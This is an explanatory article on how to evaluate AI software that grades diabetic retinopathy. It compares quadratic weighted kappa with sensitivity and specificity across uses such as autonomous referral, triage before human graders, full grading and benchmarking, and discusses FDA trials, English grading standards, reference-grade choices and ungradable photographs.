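# Choosing metrics for AI diabetic retinopathy grading: quadratic weighted kappa, sensitivity and specificity

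## Retinopathy grades, the referral line and the table behind every score

Diabetic retinopathy (DR) is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. High blood sugar harms the smallest vessels, which bulge, leak or close. When many of them have closed, the eye grows fragile replacement vessels that bleed and scar, and can eventually detach the retina. Leakage at the macula, the centre of the retina, blurs central vision and can happen at any stage of the disease. According to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (Babić, Tomić and colleagues, 2026), about a third of people with diabetes have some retinopathy and about a tenth have a form that threatens their sight.

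Retinopathy often goes unnoticed, and the International Council of Ophthalmology's *ICO Guidelines for Diabetic Eye Care* (2017) warn that even advanced disease can be present without symptoms. Laser treatment and drug injections work best before sight is lost, so health services look for the disease in people without symptoms. The UK National Screening Committee's evidence review *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026) describes the English routine. The programme invites people with diabetes from the age of 12 every one or two years. Staff take two photographs of each eye, one centred on the macula and one on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and up to three trained graders then grade them. In Scotland, software already does the first reading and passes to human graders any images that seem to show disease or are ungradable, meaning too poor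 to grade.

Anyone who buys, approves or runs retinopathy grading software needs to know how good its readings are, and researchers score them in two ways. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) measures how closely the system's severity grades match those of human experts. Sensitivity and specificity measure whether it sends the right people to an eye specialist. Readers need to know what the grades are and who counts as needing a specialist to understand either score.

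### What graders look for in a photograph

Graders base their grades on lesions, which *One Scale, Four Texts* (Rovai and Rovai, 2026) defines in a short glossary. A microaneurysm is a small red dot where a capillary wall bulges, and is usually the first visible sign. Haemorrhages are bleeds inside the retina, hard exudates are yellow deposits of fat from leaking vessels, and cotton wool spots are pale patches where the local blood supply has failed. Veins of uneven width (venous beading) and dilated or newly formed capillaries within the retina (intraretinal microvascular abnormalities, or IRMA) are more serious because they best predict the growth of new vessels. New vessels, or blood in front of the retina, mark the last stage.

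Macular oedema, the swelling that does much of the harm to central vision, is defined by retinal thickening, which a flat colour photograph cannot show. Seeing it requires a stereoscopic view or optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that images the retina in cross-section. Graders who have only a photograph use exudates near the fovea, the point of sharpest vision, as an imperfect substitute. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), OCT found oedema at the centre of the macula in 19 people, and expert readers working from photographs identified 6 of them.

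### The five international grades

Clinical researchers have long graded retinopathy on the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study (ETDRS) scale, which relies on comparison with standard photographs. Most practising doctors never used it. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema Disease Severity Scales* (2002) attributes this to too many levels and too many rules to remember. A group of 31 specialists from 16 countries agreed on a simpler version, the ICDR scale, and published it as *Proposed international clinical diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema disease severity scales* (2003). Most AI grading systems give their output on this scale. In the table below, the findings follow Cleland's summary in *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale* (2023), and the last column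 gives the International Council of Ophthalmology's advice for well-resourced health systems.

| ICDR grade | Findings | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | No abnormalities | Re-examine in 1 to 2 years |
| 1, mild | Microaneurysms only | Re-examine in 6 to 12 months |
| 2, moderate | Also haemorrhages, hard exudates or cotton wool spots, but short of grade 3 | Refer |
| 3, severe | More than 20 haemorrhages in each quarter of the retina, or venous beading in two quarters, or prominent IRMA in one | Refer; see again within 3 months |
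| 4, proliferative | New vessels, or bleeding in front of the retina | Refer; see again within 1 month |

Macular disease has a separate grade because an eye with mild retinopathy can have a badly swollen macula. Under the same advice, any macular oedema calls for referral.

The steps between the grades are uneven, and grade 2 is especially wide, covering ETDRS levels 35 to 47. The NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme's *Grading definitions for referable disease* lists the yearly risk of progression to proliferative disease for bands of ETDRS levels, and the risk rises from about 6% to about 21% across the bands that make up grade 2. The specialists who designed the scale counted moderate disease (grade 2) among its three low-risk stages, but the International Council of Ophthalmology starts referral at that grade. A health service could reasonably draw its referral line within grade 2, as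 England does.

### The English grades and where the referral line falls

Graders in England tick the lesions they see, and software turns the ticks into one grade for retinopathy (R) and one for the macula (M). The rules below come from *Features-based grading outcomes guidance*, which the screening programme updated in December 2025.

| English grade | Main findings | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
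| R0, none | No retinopathy | Routine screening |
| R1, background | Any microaneurysm or haemorrhage; exudates or cotton wool spots alongside other signs | Routine screening |
| R2, pre-proliferative | Lower risk: for example 8 or more blot haemorrhages, or venous beading in one quarter. Higher risk: much the same signs as ICDR grade 3 | Lower risk: surveillance clinic for more imaging. Higher risk: hospital |
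| R3, proliferative | Active: new vessels or fresh bleeding in front of the retina. Stable: treated disease that has settled | Active: hospital, urgently. Stable: surveillance clinic |
| M0 | No referable macular disease | Follows the R grade |
| M1 | Exudate close to the fovea, a large group of exudates in the macula, or red lesions close to the fovea with reduced vision | Surveillance clinic or hospital, by risk |

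Referable disease in England means R2, R3 or M1. People whose photographs cannot be graded also have a further examination, with a slit-lamp microscope.

Retinopathy can therefore be referable on the ICDR scale but not in England. An eye with a few haemorrhages and no sign of macular disease is ICDR grade 2, so an ophthalmologist should see it. In England the same eye is R1, and the person comes back at the next routine screen. Cleland matches R1 to both mild and moderate disease. The NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme more exactly splits the moderate grade, putting ETDRS level 35 in R1 and level 43 in R2.

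To measure how much the difference matters, Rovai and Rovai turned the written definitions into rules and applied them to annotated photographs from three public datasets. On the 310 images for which the English, international and Italian texts all gave a definite answer, 54.2% were referable under the English text and 71.9% under the 2017 international one. The images came from hospitals and show a lot of disease, so neither share resembles a screening clinic's. The gap also assumes that no retina was thickened. When Rovai and Rovai dropped that assumption, the English decision could not be determined from the photograph for any of the disputed images. A system still learns whichever referral line its trainers give it. A classifier they trained on the English labels matched 92.3% of those labels but only 79.7% of the international ones.

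Three terms for "disease that matters" recur in published evaluations, and none of them has one fixed meaning.

- *Referable* disease is whatever the programme or study in question refers. Usually that is ICDR grade 2 or worse, often with macular disease added. Uddin, Farhan and colleagues (2026), in *HierarchiRetina*, count grade 2 or worse and ungradable images, and leave the macula out.
- *More than mild* is the usual target in American trials. Abràmoff and colleagues defined it as ETDRS level 35 or higher, or macular oedema, in at least one eye. The English programme lists level 35 as mild disease and does not refer it.
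- *Sight-threatening* (or vision-threatening) disease is a smaller and more urgent group. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, a study of the EyeArt system, includes severe and proliferative retinopathy and macular oedema. The International Council of Ophthalmology leaves out severe retinopathy, and Uddin and colleagues leave out the macula.

A sensitivity of 90% for one of these targets is not comparable with 90% for another, so an evaluator should find the target's definition before looking at the number.

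### The confusion matrix and how it folds

Suppose 1,000 people attend screening. Human experts give each person an ICDR grade, which is treated as the truth and called the reference standard. An AI system grades the same people without seeing the experts' grades. A confusion matrix counts how many people received each combination of expert grade and AI grade. The numbers here are invented, and for simplicity nobody has macular disease or ungradable photographs.

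| Reference grade | System: 0 | System: 1 | System: 2 | System: 3 | System: 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 640 | 35 | 23 | 1 | 1 | 700 |
| 1 | 50 | 85 | 60 | 4 | 1 | 200 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 50 | 9 | 2 | 70 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 18 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 12 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right holds the 793 people on whom the system and the experts agree. The system misgraded the other 207, and the further a cell lies from the diagonal, the worse the error.

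The referral line between grades 1 and 2, drawn across both the rows and the columns, divides the matrix into four blocks. Adding up the cells in each block reduces the 25 numbers to four.

| | System flags | System does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referable disease (grades 2 to 4) | 90 found | 10 missed | 100 |
| No referable disease (grades 0 and 1) | 90 false alarms | 810 correctly not flagged | 900 |
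| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The usual measures are fractions taken from this small table:

- *Prevalence* is the share of people who have referable disease: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of people with referable disease whom the system flags: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- *Specificity* is the share of people without referable disease whom the system does not flag: 810 of 900, or 90%. One minus specificity, here 10%, is the false positive rate.
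- The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who have the disease: 90 of 180, or 50%.
- The *negative predictive value* is the share of unflagged people who do not have it: 810 of 820, or 98.8%.

The positive predictive value tends to confuse newcomers. Sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, yet half the people the system flags have no referable disease. People without referable disease outnumber those with it nine to one, so wrongly flagging 10% of them produces as many flags as correctly flagging 90% of the others.

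Two American trials, both using the "more than mild" line, show that predictive values depend on how common the disease is among the people tested. In the first of three studies reported in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026), Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, most of whom work for the company that makes the system, found a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 91%. Abràmoff and colleagues tested another system, which detected 173 of 198 people with disease (87%) and correctly cleared 556 of 621 without it (90%). The first system had higher sensitivity and specificity but a lower positive predictive value, 60% against 73%, because only 12.3% of the people in its study had the disease. The proportion was about 24% in Abràmoff and colleagues' trial, which had deliberately recruited extra people at high risk. An evaluator therefore cannot apply a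 trial's predictive values to a clinic where the disease is rarer.

Folding the matrix at the referral line discards information. Of the 207 errors in the invented matrix, the 100 that cross the line still count as misses or false alarms, but the other 107 no longer count as errors. One person with proliferative disease whom the system graded as moderate now counts as a success, although that person needs a specialist within weeks. A healthy person graded as proliferative counts as one false alarm, the same as a person with mild disease graded as moderate.

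Where the line falls also changes the rates while the system stays the same. Move it up to grade 3, to isolate severe and proliferative disease, and 30 people lie above it. The system puts 23 of them at grade 3 or 4, so sensitivity drops from 90% to 77%, and specificity rises to 98%. Six of the seven people it misses are among those it graded as moderate, and they would still reach a specialist. Uddin and colleagues saw the same pattern in 58,689 real images: sensitivity was 83.2% for referable disease and 68.1% for vision-threatening disease, and of the 950 vision-threatening cases the system missed, it had graded 819 as moderate. (Moving this line redefines the disease. Adjusting how readily a system flags people is a different operation, with its own threshold.)

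The fold is this simple only when the ICDR grade alone decides referral. A five-by-five matrix doesn't record macular disease, so it can't be used to calculate sensitivity for "grade 2 or worse, or macular disease". It also has no category for ungradable images. Uddin and colleagues counted these as referrals when calculating referral rates. For QWK, they excluded images that the experts had called ungradable and treated the system's own "ungradable" calls as grade 4.

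### Two habits of reporting

Machine-learning researchers usually summarise the whole matrix in one number. *Quasi-multimodal-based pathophysiological feature learning for retinal disease diagnosis* (2026) is typical in ranking a new grading method against nine others by QWK, precision and accuracy. QWK corrects for chance agreement and penalises each error by the square of its distance in grades, so it draws on all 25 cells. Clinical trialists first reduce the grades to two categories, above and below the referral line. Abràmoff and colleagues had to beat 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, and Dvey-Aharon and colleagues had to beat 82% and 87%. Neither trial had a target for agreement across the grades.

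A single set of predictions can produce both kinds of score. Uddin and colleagues reported a QWK of 0.804 for theirs, along with a sensitivity of 83.2% and a specificity of 94.7% for referral. A screening manager could not work out from the QWK alone that the system misses about one referable case in six, or from the two referral rates alone how often it mistakes proliferative disease for moderate.

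## Deciding what the system will be used for

Suppose two health services buy the same software and run it on the 1,000 invented people in the confusion matrix above. A group of family practices with no eye specialist sends everyone graded 2 or worse to hospital. It refers 90 people correctly, misses 10 and refers 90 others unnecessarily. A screening programme with its own human graders dismisses only the people the software grades 0 and has the graders read everyone else's photographs. It dismisses 693 people, 3 of whom have referable disease. The graders read the photographs of the other 307, of whom 210 do not have referable disease.

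In the practices, sensitivity and specificity for referable disease are both 90%. In the programme, sensitivity is 97% and specificity is 77%. The programme's 210 false alarms would overwhelm an eye clinic if each led to a hospital visit, but each needs only one human reading, and the graders' workload still falls by 69%. QWK is identical in both settings because the software gave each person the same grade in both. An evaluator therefore has to decide who will act on the output, and how, before choosing a metric.

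| Use | Who acts on the output | A miss costs | A false alarm costs | Score to start from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral with no human reader | Clinic staff and the patient | Untreated disease until the next screen | An unnecessary specialist visit | Sensitivity and specificity for referral, and the share of people who get a result |
| Triage before human graders | Human graders | Untreated disease until the next screen, unless a quality check finds it | One human reading | Sensitivity for referable disease, then the share of images left to read |
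| Full grading | Whoever books the next appointment | A late recall or a late urgent referral, depending on the grades confused | An early recall or a wasted urgent slot | The whole confusion matrix, with QWK as a summary |
| Ranking models on a benchmark | Researchers | Effort spent on the weaker model | The same | QWK on shared images |

### Referral from a clinic with no human reader

In this use, a nurse or assistant takes the photographs, the software reports whether it has detected disease, and the clinic acts on that report without anyone checking it. If the software misses disease, the patient goes home reassured and may not be examined again for a year or more. A false alarm causes the patient some worry and an extra trip, and takes an appointment from someone else.

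IDx-DR was the first system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared for this use, in 2018. Babić and colleagues give the main results of its pivotal trial: among 900 participants at 10 primary care sites, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. (The plain fractions from the trial's counts are 87.4% and 89.5%, and some later documents quote those.)

In 2026 Dvey-Aharon and colleagues published three trials of a competitor, AEYE-DS. Staff who had never photographed a retina took one picture of each eye. If the software rejected a picture, they could make three attempts, then widen the pupil with drops and make three more. A professional photographer then took a fuller set of images, including OCT scans. Three readers at an independent centre graded these without seeing the software's results, and the majority grade was used. The trials again tested detection of disease that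 was more than mild.

| Trial | People and camera | Goals (sensitivity, specificity) | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) | Imaged successfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 900, desktop | 85%, 82.5% | 87.2% | 90.7% | 96% |
| AEYE-1 | 531, desktop | 82%, 87% | 93% (83–97%) | 91% (88–94%) | 99% |
| AEYE-2 | 317 people from AEYE-1, handheld | 82%, 87% | 92% (79–97%) | 94% (90–96%) | 99% |
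| AEYE-3 | 365, handheld | 82%, 87% | 93% (80–97%) | 89% (85–92%) | 99% |

The paper's title speaks of over 1,200 patients, but that total counts the AEYE-2 participants twice. Roughly 900 different people took part.

The goals in the table are hard to compare directly. In AEYE-1, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) had to clear the 82% goal, according to the company's FDA submission, republished by the consultancy Innolitics (2022). The software found 53 of 57 people with disease, so the lower end was 83.3% and the trial passed. With one more miss, the lower end would have been about 81% and the trial would have failed. IDx-DR's estimate beat 85%, but the lower end of its interval was 81.9%, so it would have narrowly missed AEYE-1's goal, as would both handheld studies of AEYE-DS. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues describe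 all three of their trials as exceeding the goals, which is true of the estimates but not of all the lower ends.

The FDA cleared the handheld version in April 2024. Its published summary, FDA (2024), reports that sensitivity in AEYE-3 was 90%, with an interval from 77% to 96%, when the readers used OCT scans as well as photographs to decide who had disease. The 2026 paper leaves this figure out. In the same study, 75% of people got a result from the first set of pictures. The 99% in the table includes people who needed several attempts or drops, so a busy clinic should plan time for these.

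For the AEYE-1 submission, the company also ran a second analysis with two photographs per eye. The software found 54 of the 57 people with disease, one more than before, but false alarms rose from 35 to 46 and specificity missed the 87% goal. The company argued that this increase "is not too high and does not involve any risks". However, *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening* (Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues, 2025) warns that in population screening even a small drop in specificity can lengthen hospital waiting lists and delay treatment for people who need it. Which view is right probably depends on the scale of the service. Eleven extra false alarms among 462 people would add little work for one practice. At the same rate, screening the roughly 2.7 million people who attend in England each year would generate more than 60,000 extra visits.

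### What the FDA requires

The FDA created a new class of device for IDx-DR (Innolitics, *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR*). Under the federal regulation for that class, as of August 2026, manufacturers must report sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, each with a confidence interval, for every endpoint the device reports (eCFR, *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*). They must test the device under the expected conditions of use and measure how much results vary with the operator and the camera. They must also train users to take usable photographs and show that the training works.

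The rule sets no minimum for any of these measures and does not mention kappa. The numerical goals come from the individual trials. A later manufacturer usually has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. AEYE-DS used IDx-DR as its comparison, and the handheld AEYE-DS used the desktop version. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) lists another system, iPredict-DR, as cleared by this route in July 2026. A buyer cannot assume that two cleared systems have met the same standard of accuracy.

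Regulators also clear a system only for a stated use. AEYE-DS is cleared for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy and are photographed with one of two named cameras. The English programme also screens children, and it keeps recalling people with known background retinopathy. The AEYE-DS trials included neither group, so their results don't show how the software would perform on these patients.

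### Triage before human graders

A programme that already employs graders can use software to reduce their workload. In the current English routine, as Macdonald and colleagues describe it, a primary grader can close a case alone if there is no retinopathy. A secondary grader, who does not see the primary grader's decision, reads all other cases and 10% of those graded as having no retinopathy, and an arbitrator settles disagreements. Software could replace the primary grader or filter images before any human grading. As a filter, it normally separates "no disease" from everything else, including background retinopathy and ungradable images.

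Most of the possible reduction in grading workload comes from images with no disease or low-risk disease, which make up about 90% of the total. The size of the reduction depends heavily on the product. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues) found that the share of people with no retinopathy who were flagged ranged from 4.3% to 61.4% across eight systems.

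A miss is as serious here as in a clinic with no human reader, because nobody looks at most of the photographs the software dismisses. In the invented programme, the 10% check would add about 69 readings and catch, on average, only 0.3 of the 3 missed people. The check is mainly useful for revealing that a system has begun to fail, and Macdonald and colleagues suggest checking a larger share when the software is new.

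A false alarm does little harm only if the human grader overturns it. Graders who can see the software's answer may lean towards it (anchoring). If they do, some people will be referred to hospital unnecessarily. For this reason, Macdonald and colleagues want evaluators to measure the accuracy of the whole pathway, including the human graders. They also cite a 2016 assessment by Tufail and colleagues, which found that two systems cost less than human grading but gave fewer people the right screening outcome, largely because of false alarms.

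Scotland has used automated first reading since 2011, while screening programmes in the rest of the UK rely on human graders alone. The Scottish software follows rules that programmers wrote, whereas newer systems learn patterns from large numbers of graded images. Scotland's experience shows that a national service can run this kind of triage for many years. It is weaker evidence about the newer systems, which may make different mistakes and can change when their makers retrain them.

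### The English standard for human graders

England has no equivalent long record with software, but it does have a numerical standard for the human graders whose work the software would take over. *The management of grading quality* (Taylor and Widdowson, 2015) sets out this standard, and Rudnicka and colleagues still cite it as the one in force. Graders take regular online tests, and Public Health England's *Diabetic eye screening* defines full participation as 200 image sets a year.

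| Result in the tests | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity above 85% and specificity above 80% | Adequate |
| Sensitivity above 80% but no higher than 85%, or specificity of 80% or less | Amber flag: closer monitoring and perhaps retraining |
| Sensitivity of 80% or less | Red flag: no unsupervised grading until performance recovers |

Low sensitivity can stop a grader from working alone, while low specificity by itself leads only to support and review. The difference fits a pathway in which a colleague will usually catch a false alarm.

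The same figures are poorly suited as a pass mark for software. The programme derived them from the results of 1,200 graders in 140,000 tests to find people who performed much worse than their peers. It did not base them on how many missed cases the service could tolerate. A weak grader also reads only a share of the images and can be retrained, while a single system would read everyone's and repeat the same mistake each time. A filter that only just passed at 85% would dismiss up to 15 of every 100 people with referable disease. The invented programme's 97% is a more sensible target.

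### Why there are two floors and no minimum kappa

The FDA rule gives no reason for preferring sensitivity and specificity. Taylor and Widdowson come closer to explaining the choice. They write that the English tests measure whether graders identify referable disease, "rather than their ability to accurately agree with the guide grade", which is the grade three experts settled on. They also point out that a grader could achieve high sensitivity by calling every image diseased. A minimum sensitivity therefore needs to be paired with a minimum specificity.

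If a regulator sets only a minimum kappa, a system can make up for more errors of one kind with fewer of the other. AEYE-1 had 4 misses among 57 positive cases and 35 false alarms among 405 negative ones, which gives a kappa of 0.68. (Quadratic weighting makes no difference here because the output is only yes or no.) A system that missed 20 of the 57 and raised 9 false alarms would also have a kappa of 0.68, but its sensitivity would be 65% instead of 93%. A regulator who required only a kappa of 0.65 would have to pass both.

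Kappa also depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. If AEYE-DS kept the same sensitivity and specificity in a clinic where 30% of people had the disease, its kappa would rise from 0.68 to 0.81. A manufacturer could therefore meet a minimum kappa by testing the system in a group where more people have the disease.

The two floors are also limited because they count every miss equally, however severe the disease. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues report that AEYE-DS detected everyone at ETDRS level 43 or higher in all three trials, so the retinopathy it missed was at level 35, which England would not refer without macular disease. Another system could reach the same 93% while missing people with new vessels. Rudnicka and colleagues note that England's own standard has no separate floor for proliferative disease, but an evaluator can add one.

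### Full grading for recall intervals and follow-up

Some services need the grade itself. In England, people with no retinopathy at two screens in a row now wait 24 months for the next one, while those with background retinopathy come back after a year. Whether a person is graded 0 or 1 therefore affects when they are next seen, although both grades are below the referral threshold. In the invented matrix, the system graded 50 people with mild disease as healthy. These errors don't affect sensitivity or specificity for referral, but some of these people could wait 24 months for their next screen instead of 12. The system also gave 4 of the 12 people with proliferative disease a lower grade, so they might see a specialist months late.

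The harm an error causes depends on which two grades the system confused. Macdonald and colleagues contrast grading a healthy eye as background retinopathy, which is unlikely to hurt anyone, with grading sight-threatening disease as healthy, which is likely to cause considerable harm. They recommend publishing the full confusion matrix with confidence intervals. Quadratic weighted kappa is a reasonable summary of that matrix because it penalises the more harmful of these errors much more heavily. But it gives every one-grade error the same penalty, so grading a healthy eye as mild counts the same as grading moderate disease as mild, even though only the latter makes a patient miss a referral.

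Approval for full grading would therefore need a minimum performance at every threshold where the patient's care changes. The FDA already asks for results on each endpoint the device reports, which is consistent with this. Five grades have four thresholds between them, and macular disease needs its own. EyeArt covers some of these thresholds by reporting two levels of disease. According to Innolitics' *EyeArt v2.2.0*, sensitivity with one of the device's two cameras was 94.4% and specificity 91.1% for more than mild disease, and 96.8% and 91.6% for vision-threatening disease.

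Finding enough people with advanced disease is difficult in practice. The invented system correctly graded 8 of 12 people with proliferative disease (67%), with a confidence interval of 39% to 86%. Evaluators can add advanced cases to the test set. Macdonald and colleagues accept this for studying rare outcomes but not as a substitute for a large series of consecutive patients, because specificity and cost estimates from such a set no longer apply to the screening population.

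To follow progression, the system also has to give the same grade at two visits when the disease hasn't changed. The invented system gives the correct grade to only 85 of the 200 people with mild disease. If its errors at two visits were independent, about two thirds of people whose mild disease had stayed the same would appear to have got better or worse. Real errors are probably less independent than that, since software tends to repeat its mistakes on the same eye, but the evaluator has to measure this. The AEYE-DS researchers photographed about 20 people up to twelve times each with each type of camera. Three operators got the same answer for 98% of comparisons with the desktop camera and 95% with the handheld one. Those were yes-or-no answers, and agreement on five grades would almost certainly be lower.

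### Ranking models on a research benchmark

A researcher comparing ten new models on a public set of graded photographs is deciding which one to develop further. A wrong choice wastes time and computing but does not affect any patient's referral. QWK suits this decision well because it gives credit for near misses and does not require the researcher to choose a referral threshold when there may not yet be a clinic to use the model.

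The ranking is only fair if every model grades the same images. Macdonald and colleagues point out that running all the candidate commercial systems on one dataset gives a better idea of their relative performance than separate studies do. Using the same images matters at least as much for QWK, which depends on the mix of grades. Researchers can make a benchmark more useful to health services by publishing each model's confusion matrix beside its QWK. A screening manager can then split the grades at the local referral threshold and count how many people who needed referral each model would have missed.

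## Preparing the test set: reference grades, ungradable images and the unit counted

Two evaluators can run the same software on the same photographs and publish different scores if they use different reference grades, handle ungradable photographs differently, or differ in whether they count images, eyes or people. These choices change QWK, sensitivity and specificity, sometimes by more than the gap between competing systems.

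### Who supplies the true grade

The reference standard for a retinal photograph is expert opinion, and experts disagree. The simplest option is a single grader. Vassallo, Delfino and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, compared a system called DAIRET with one experienced ophthalmologist's grades for 1,051 people at a hospital in Lodi, Italy. Another option is a majority vote among graders who work separately. Nissen, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy*, used three ophthalmologists and excluded any eye that received three different grades. The slowest option is adjudication, in which specialists grade alone and then discuss every disagreement until they agree.

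*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) measured how much these options differ. The researchers, most of them at Google, had three retina specialists adjudicate the grades for 1,958 photographs from screening clinics. Three ophthalmologists and a deep-learning algorithm graded the same photographs independently. The table compares each with the adjudicated grades on the 1,813 fully gradable photographs. Sensitivity and specificity are for ICDR grade 2 or worse, without macular disease.

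| Grader | QWK | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each ophthalmologist alone | 0.80–0.84 | 75–76% | 98–99% |
| Majority of the three ophthalmologists | 0.87 | 83.8% | 98.1% |
| Each retina specialist alone, before discussion | 0.80–0.91 | 74–82% | 99% |
| Majority of the three specialists, before discussion | 0.91 | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Algorithm | 0.84 | 97.1% | 92.3% |

Newer systems have long since replaced the algorithm, but the human results still matter to anyone planning a test. Each ophthalmologist, working alone, missed about a quarter of the referable images. The three specialists' majority vote missed 25 of the 210 images that the same specialists judged referable after discussion.

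A specialist then reviewed the 193 images on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the adjudicated grade. The most common cause was a missed microaneurysm (36%), followed by artefacts such as dust on the lens that resembled a lesion (20%), and disagreement over whether a red spot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage (16%). Missing a microaneurysm usually changes the grade from mild disease to none, which lowers QWK slightly and leaves referral unchanged. Confusing a microaneurysm with a haemorrhage can change the referral decision, because in an eye with no other lesions the grade is 1 or 2 depending on how that spot is classified.

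During discussion, the specialists also found that the written definitions were unclear in places, for example on how many haemorrhages make a case severe, and they agreed on more precise definitions. Another panel might have settled those cases differently, so even adjudicated grades partly reflect the panel's own conventions.

### How disagreement limits the score a system can earn

A perfect system would give every photograph in Krause and colleagues' set its adjudicated grade. An evaluator who could afford only one grader might score that system against the ophthalmologist with the lowest QWK, which was 0.80 against the adjudicated grades. The system would then also get 0.80, because QWK is the same whichever of two graders is the reference. Its sensitivity would be about 82%, because it would not flag about 34 images that the ophthalmologist had wrongly called referable. It would also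 be marked as having about 50 false positives, all of them real cases that the ophthalmologist had missed.

Against the specialists' majority vote, the same perfect system would reach a QWK of 0.91, a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%. A system can score higher only by learning the graders' habits, including their mistakes. Before setting a target, an evaluator should therefore have a second qualified person grade part of the test set. If the QWK between the two graders is 0.82, a product that scores 0.90 against one of them has probably learned to imitate that person. A difference of 0.02 between two products may then not reflect how well they grade disease.

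The choice of reference can also make an improvement look smaller than it is. Krause and colleagues compared an older model with an improved one using the AUC, which measures how well a system ranks referable images above the rest (1 is perfect). The improved model's AUC was higher by 0.034 when measured against the specialists' majority vote and by 0.044 when measured against the adjudicated grades.

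### References that favour one side

A comparison between software and people is fair only if the reference is equally independent of both. The reference in Krause and colleagues' study did not quite meet this condition. The specialists' own first grades fed into the consensus, which helped their scores. The developers had tuned the algorithm on 3,737 other images graded under the same adjudication protocol, whereas the ophthalmologists had taken no part in the discussions that refined the definitions. Part of the algorithm's lead in sensitivity may therefore come from having learned the panel's conventions, but the lead is too large for that to explain all of it, and the developers had deliberately set the algorithm to flag images readily.

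Adjudicating only the disagreements introduces a different bias, because an error that the software and the human grader share counts as correct for both. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, compared an algorithm with the local graders in Thailand's national screening programme on 25,326 images. Specialists reviewed mainly the images on which the algorithm and the graders disagreed, but also a random 5% of those on which they agreed, so the study could estimate the size of this bias. In that 5% sample, the specialists upheld the shared answer on referable retinopathy 96.2% of the time.

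When the researchers applied the 3.8% error rate to the many thousands of images that nobody had reviewed, the algorithm's estimated sensitivity fell from 96.8% to 86.2% and the local graders' from 73.4% to 61.1%. The algorithm was still more sensitive than the graders, but a health service relying on the first figure would expect it to miss about 3 in 100 referable images, when the better estimate is 14. The shortcut also meant that the panel had not separated grade 0 from grade 1, so the researchers merged the two, and their QWK of 0.85 is not comparable with one calculated on five grades.

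Excluding disputed images also makes a test easier, because those are the images on which software is most likely to err. Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, excluded images on which two ophthalmologists disagreed about whether any retinopathy was present, and acknowledged that this might inflate the results. Public datasets need checking too. Rovai and Rovai found that one photograph appears twice in IDRiD, a public set of graded images, with different grades.

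A reasonable minimum for an approval study is two graders who cannot see the system's output or each other's grades, and a specialist panel to review every disagreement. The panel should also read a random sample of the agreements, as the Thai study shows, because otherwise nobody can estimate how many errors the graders and the software share.

### Photographs that nobody can grade

If the human graders cannot read a poor photograph, there is no reference grade to compare with the system's output. If only the system cannot read it, there is a reference grade but no output to score. Evaluators can leave the person out, count the person as flagged, or count the result as an error.

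The Australian study *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Scheetz, Koca and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the results depend on the rule. The researchers photographed 236 people with diabetes at hospital outpatient clinics and Aboriginal health services. They used the English definition of referable disease, including macular oedema. Thirty-three people had no usable reference grade, mostly because of small pupils or cataract. The AI system graded 22 of them as referable, 7 as not referable and 4 as ungradable. The fractions below come from the study's table of counts.

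| Treatment of the 33 people | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 31 of 32 (96.9%) | 150 of 171 (87.7%) |
| Assume all had referable disease; "ungradable" counts as a flag | 57 of 65 (87.7%) | 150 of 171 (87.7%) |
| Assume all had referable disease; "ungradable" counts as a miss | 53 of 65 (81.5%) | 150 of 171 (87.7%) |
| Assume none had referable disease; "ungradable" counts as a flag | 31 of 32 (96.9%) | 157 of 204 (77.0%) |

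Scheetz and colleagues reported a worst-case sensitivity of 85.9%, slightly below the 87.7% calculated from their counts. Both are about ten points below the headline figure. It is very unlikely that all 33 excluded people had referable disease, so the worst case is a lower limit rather than an estimate. But disease was probably more common among them than among those included, because they were older (a median of 65 years against 56) and had had diabetes for longer (20 years against 13).

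Counting an ungradable result as a flag makes sense where the clinic actually refers those people, as Australian guidelines advise. The EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results*, part of its guidance on reporting diagnostic studies, describes the stricter rule, a "worst-case scenario" in which an unclear result counts as a miss in someone with the disease and as a false alarm in anyone else. This rule prevents a system from improving its score by rejecting difficult images, as it can when the evaluator excludes rejected images.

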